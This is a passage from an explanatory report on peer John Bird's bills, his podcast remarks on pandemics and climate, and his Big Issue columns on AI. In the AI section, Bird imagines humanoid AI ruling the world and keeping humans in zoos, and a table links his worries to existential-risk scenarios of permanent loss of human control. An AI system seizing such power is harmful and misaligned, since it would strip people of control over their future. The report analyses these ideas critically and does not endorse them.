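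According to Brian and Hilton, the APPG organised a letter to the Attorney General on the rights of future generations. Bird and Fell signed it jointly, and 15 MPs added their names. The Attorney General's office replied that existing arrangements were sufficient, set out its concerns about the bill and stressed the government's climate policies.

The APPG's staff also wrote a joint article for Bird and Fell before a week of campaigning in January 2021. The article encouraged MPs to sign up for five-minute sessions in which young supporters would ask them to back the bill, and 66 MPs took part.

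### The poverty prevention bill

Bird's next bill was about poverty alone. He introduced the first version, UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* (2024), on 13 March 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for that summer's election. He brought it back as UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* (2025) on 29 January 2025. He told Big Issue that it did not have "a snowball in hell's chance" of government support, but that he wanted to keep campaigning for prevention.

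The 2025 version, UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]*, has six clauses. The prime minister would have to set up the new ministry within six months, and only an Act of Parliament could abolish it. The ministry would set binding targets for reducing poverty. The government would have to sort all its spending on poverty under Bird's PECC scheme, which the bill names. The bill does not mention future generations, existential or catastrophic risk, pandemics, climate change or technology, and it does not require any forecasts.

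In January 2026, Big Issue reported that Bird was trying to add binding child poverty targets to the government's bill on children's wellbeing and schools.

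## His interviews and columns on pandemics, climate and artificial intelligence

Bird chooses his own subjects in his Big Issue columns and digresses freely in interviews, so both are better guides to his opinions than bills and letters that other people helped to write. He repeatedly discusses climate change, but mentions pandemics mostly to illustrate other points. He has written at least three columns about artificial intelligence, none of which mentions his Future Generations Bill.

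His most revealing interview was in 2022 with Hear This Idea, a podcast with roots in effective altruism. One of its hosts, Luca Righetti, told listeners that Bird "comes at this topic from a pretty different angle" than many effective altruists.

### Pandemic readiness

Bird told the podcast that Britain had misjudged its readiness for a pandemic. By his account, the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the worst emergencies the country might face, concluded in October 2019 that preparations were good. The government then closed its pandemic committee, he said. He said Britain had thought it was the best prepared country in the world but at times looked like the worst. He blamed the habit of looking only two or perhaps five years ahead, and wanted the 25-year view that his bill required.

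He did not name the committee, and he may have confused the register with another assessment, since the government published editions in 2017 and 2020 but none in 2019. His story also supports Larks and Myers's doubts about a longer horizon, because in his account officials had thought about pandemics but were wrong about how ready they were. A longer view would help more with preparations that take years to become useful, such as building vaccine factories.

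Bird's other explanation was austerity. He said the coalition government had set out in 2010 to save 3 to 5% of public spending and saved only 1.5%, while some areas lost 30 or 40% of their councils' social support. He also said hospitals were already 85% full by 2020, largely with poor people in bad health. He gave no sources for these figures. His argument is still a sensible one about catastrophic risk, because spare beds and a healthier population would save lives in almost any outbreak, though they would help much less against a virus far deadlier than COVID-19.

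The other host, Fin Moorhouse, suggested that longer-term planning might have led the government to stockpile masks, which could have saved tens of thousands of lives. Bird answered that prevention meant giving people the skills to escape poverty, so that they ate better and stayed out of hospital, but he did not address masks. He also described "social echoing", his scheme for getting people to see what they contribute to those around them. He had tried it in Northampton in 2018 and admitted that it "kind of didn't quite work", but said some of the people involved were the first to check on old and ill neighbours when COVID-19 arrived.

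### Climate change and poverty

Bird wanted climate policy to pass "through the prism of the fight against poverty", meaning that the same measures should deal with both. He recalled talking to David Cameron, before Cameron became prime minister, about green jobs for people like Big Issue sellers. They would learn a trade while insulating homes and planting forests. He complained that the environment had always been "a very posh person's issue", and wanted it to matter to a woman on the third floor of a block of council flats.

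This is a better reply to Lord Lilley's complaint about what climate policy costs the poor than any he gave in the Lords. If the policy gives poor people jobs and warmer homes, they gain from it too. But the reply only works for measures of that kind. A tax on fuel would still hurt poor people unless the government gave the money back.

Sometimes the two aims conflict, and Bird described a case where he had to choose. A homeless charity asked him to support a hostel extension that would have meant clearing a couple of acres of very old woodland. The council had refused permission and offered a larger site on previously developed land. The charity objected that this would delay the opening by six months to a year. Bird sided with the council, and the charity accused him of putting "posh things like the environment" ahead of homelessness. His choice sacrificed fairly little, since the homeless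 people would still have got their hostel, but it is good evidence that he applies the future generations principle when it is awkward for him.

He was also attracted to technological solutions. He said he had gone to COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, to look for practical answers, and had met a woman whose company extracts water from air. He was interested in making clouds rain and in growing algae at sea, which he thought could absorb 70 to 80% of "the carbon". He offered no evidence for that figure. He also did not ask what side effects such large interventions might have, although unintended consequences are his main argument for the bill.

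In his columns, Bird sounds more alarmed about the climate than about any other global danger. In *Our toxic echo for tomorrow's generation*, probably from 2019, he recounted asking in the Lords whether the government would put the country on an emergency footing because of "how existentially serious climate change is becoming". He compared politicians who failed to act with those who appeased Hitler, and proposed a law like the Welsh one. He seems to have used "existentially" to mean "extremely", and did not say that climate change might wipe out humanity. Much of the column is about his visit to a hospital and a man he saw on the wrong side of a motorway bridge barrier.

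In another column for Big Issue, written soon after COP26, he said he had seen the climate crisis in every picture at an exhibition of Constable's landscapes. He also described an MP asking him whether his bill would help a constituent with an urgent problem. "No, it won't," Bird replied, adding that the constituent might not have had the problem if MPs had done their job twenty years before.

### Asteroids, Ukraine and the people to come

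Bird brought up CSER unprompted in the podcast interview, while recommending *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians fail to deal with a comet heading for Earth. He said he had "on occasions, done things with CSER" and that asteroids were "up there with existential risks". He was speaking for himself and using the term in its proper sense. He did not say how likely such an impact was or what governments should do about it, and moved straight on to the war in Ukraine.

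He thought that a future generations law passed fifty years earlier might have prevented the war. He believed the West had helped to produce a dictatorship by antagonising the Soviet Union and then humiliating it when it collapsed. Similarly, he said American support for fighters against the Soviet army in Afghanistan had created the conditions for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both are examples of his argument about unintended consequences. He admitted that he did not know how the law would have dealt with Russia, beyond better education. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but Moorhouse said he was shocked by how little philanthropists gave to organisations working on nuclear security.

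Moorhouse also made the main argument for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a leading moral priority. He said there might be an incredible number of generations still to come, so it was blinkered to treat the present as the only important time. He told Bird he did not have to agree, then asked for reading recommendations, which left Bird little chance to respond. When Moorhouse returned to longtermism at the end and suggested that the two sides keep talking, Bird said "Yeah" and urged listeners not to be frightened of the abstract. Bird then talked again about council tenants, this time in Hackney, and said he hoped they would put the environment on their list of priorities.

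Bird explained his principle as asking what a decision will do in "10, 20, 30, 50 years", including to people not yet born. That covers children and grandchildren. Many longtermists consider extinction far worse than other disasters because of the size of the whole future population. Bird's principle does not depend on that size, and he did not make the longtermist argument, though he may well accept it.

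### Three columns on artificial intelligence

When the podcast interview turned to what he writes about, Bird said that "technology and gadgetry" were anaesthetising children and limiting their ability to take in new ideas. He did not mention AI. He continues this complaint in his later columns on AI, although the earliest of them is closer to science fiction.

Bird's Big Issue column *AI might show the way, but only humanity can save us* appeared at a New Year, probably in 2023 or later, since he already describes AI as a conversationalist. He compares AI to a plastic duck because both are extensions of human thinking. But he says nobody designs a duck to attack them in the bath, whereas people are developing AI as "a lethal weapon". He expects AI to fight wars and do police work, and suspects that the arms and entertainment industries will have the most influence over it.

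He then imagines a better outcome. People have failed to end poverty or deal with climate change because their appetites get in the way, so they may have to leave the job to "humanity mark II". These humanoids would have no race or gender and would not carry thousands of years of psychological damage. They might not want to invade their neighbours or pile up money. But they might also rule the world and keep our descendants in zoos. Bird apologises for being "rather fanciful" and hopes that people will develop the social tools to manage without AI.

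The zoo would count as an existential catastrophe if the humanoids' rule were permanent, because humanity would have lost its future even though people survived. But Bird doesn't explain how the humanoids would take power or why nobody could stop them. In his hopeful version, he says that AI is an extension of us because we make it, but then supposes that it could be free of our faults. Researchers who worry about AI see making it free of those faults as the hard part, and Bird addresses it only with the phrase "well-designed".

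*Why we should rename artificial intelligence to 'unnatural intelligence'*, which Bird wrote for Big Issue, dates from the summer of 2024. He had been reading a review of *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book about mobile phones and childhood. Bird argues that human life was artificial long before AI, and his examples include electric light, cars, slums and the class system. He expects AI to make the world more unnatural, and sees "no world leadership to challenge and control what's coming down the line". He writes that "we are screwed" if people don't win control of their "galloping artificiality".

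In the column, those lines refer to a gradual decline of "human sentiment and naturalness" that nobody controls and that Bird blames mainly on phones. Out of context, they could come from a campaign against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He was partly right about leadership, because governments had held two AI safety summits by then, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but had agreed no binding international limits.

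Big Issue's *Why working as a butcher's boy made me feel like an earlier...*, probably from the first half of 2025, likens Bird's boyhood job to AI. In 1960, aged 14, he delivered meat for the Queen's butchers in Knightsbridge. He once climbed six flights of stairs to a customer's door, where a girl announced, "The meat has arrived." He writes that customers treated him as a machine with no history or personality, and that in this sense AI has existed for thousands of years. He puts himself in a line with the builders of the pyramids, the mill workers of the early Industrial Revolution and enslaved Africans.

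He then asks whether people who hand their decisions to AI will become "thicker" and less able to find their way in the world. He argues that "addictive capitalism" always needs a new addiction to invest in, and that it may reduce people to extensions of their machines, working and consuming to make billionaires richer. His own account suggests a limit to the comparison with his childhood, because the labourers he describes kept their talents and skills however badly their employers treated them, while people who depended on AI might lose theirs.

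The style and subjects of the last two columns are Bird's own. The APPG for Future Generations lost its registration in March 2024, before either column appeared, so its staff probably had no part in them.

### How the harms compare with existential risk

Several of the harms Bird describes have a counterpart in arguments about existential risk, but he usually stops well short of it.

| Harm | What Bird wrote | Nearest existential-risk argument |
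|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI will fight wars, and the arms industry may shape it | AI could start or worsen a war that civilisation does not survive |
| Rule by machines | Humanoids might keep people in zoos | Humanity could permanently lose control of its future |
| Lost judgement | People who leave decisions to AI may become "thicker" | People could become too dependent on AI to take back control |
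| Addiction | Businesses profit from phones and other distractions | None |
| Concentrated wealth | Technology enriches billionaires and enslaves others | A small group could use AI to seize power permanently |

Only his remarks about rule by machines describe an existential risk as they stand, and he calls the passage containing them fanciful. In the butcher's boy column he also calls his comparison of workers with AI fanciful. He does not say this of the loss of judgement, which seems to worry him more. He returned to that worry in a column of 8 July 2026, *How a journey on the train suggests living in the real world...*, where he described writing in a notebook with "my brain unshrunk by AI". The rest of that column is about selfish passengers absorbed in their phones.

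His comments on addiction and wealth are social criticism, and he would have reason to make them even if AI never became much more capable. He does not discuss job losses from AI in any of the three columns, which is odd for a campaigner against poverty. He also does not mention the possibility of AI helping someone make a virus, although he signed a letter in 2020 that warned of both pandemics and unchecked technology.

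Bird has not yet proposed a policy for AI, although he has used a column to ask the government for an emergency response and a new law on climate. His complaint about world leadership implies that somebody ought to control AI, but he suggests no treaty, regulator or safety test. The New Year column recommends relying less on party politics and uniting communities against poverty and climate change. In 2024 he said that phones could help people who used them moderately.

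### Recent columns and the ControlAI statement

AI has remained a minor subject for him. Big Issue's list of his work, *John Bird*, includes about twenty columns from roughly May to December 2026. Judging by their titles, most are about poverty, homelessness or Andy Burnham, the new prime minister. Only the train column has a title about technology, even in the broadest sense, and one other connects saving puffins with ending poverty.

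The magazine covers AI far more often than Bird does. Big Issue's *AI*, a list of its recent articles on the subject, includes pieces on data centres, AI-generated abuse and the question "Will AI be the end of humanity?" Paul McNamee, the magazine's editor, wrote the one about Ireland's basic income for artists. None is credited to Bird, the magazine's founder, so the list is not evidence of his own interest in AI.

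In May 2026, Bird was also not listed among the supporters of the *Campaign Statement* of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians since November 2024 and that more than 100 lawmakers support the campaign. Some of these supporters sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so the great majority of MPs and peers are not on the list either. It is not known whether ControlAI ever approached Bird.

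Bird's absence from the list is not opposition, and the names on it make his absence hard to interpret. They include Bambos Charalambous, who once chaired the APPG alongside him, and Lord Bethell and Lord Moylan, who both spoke against his proposals in the Lords.
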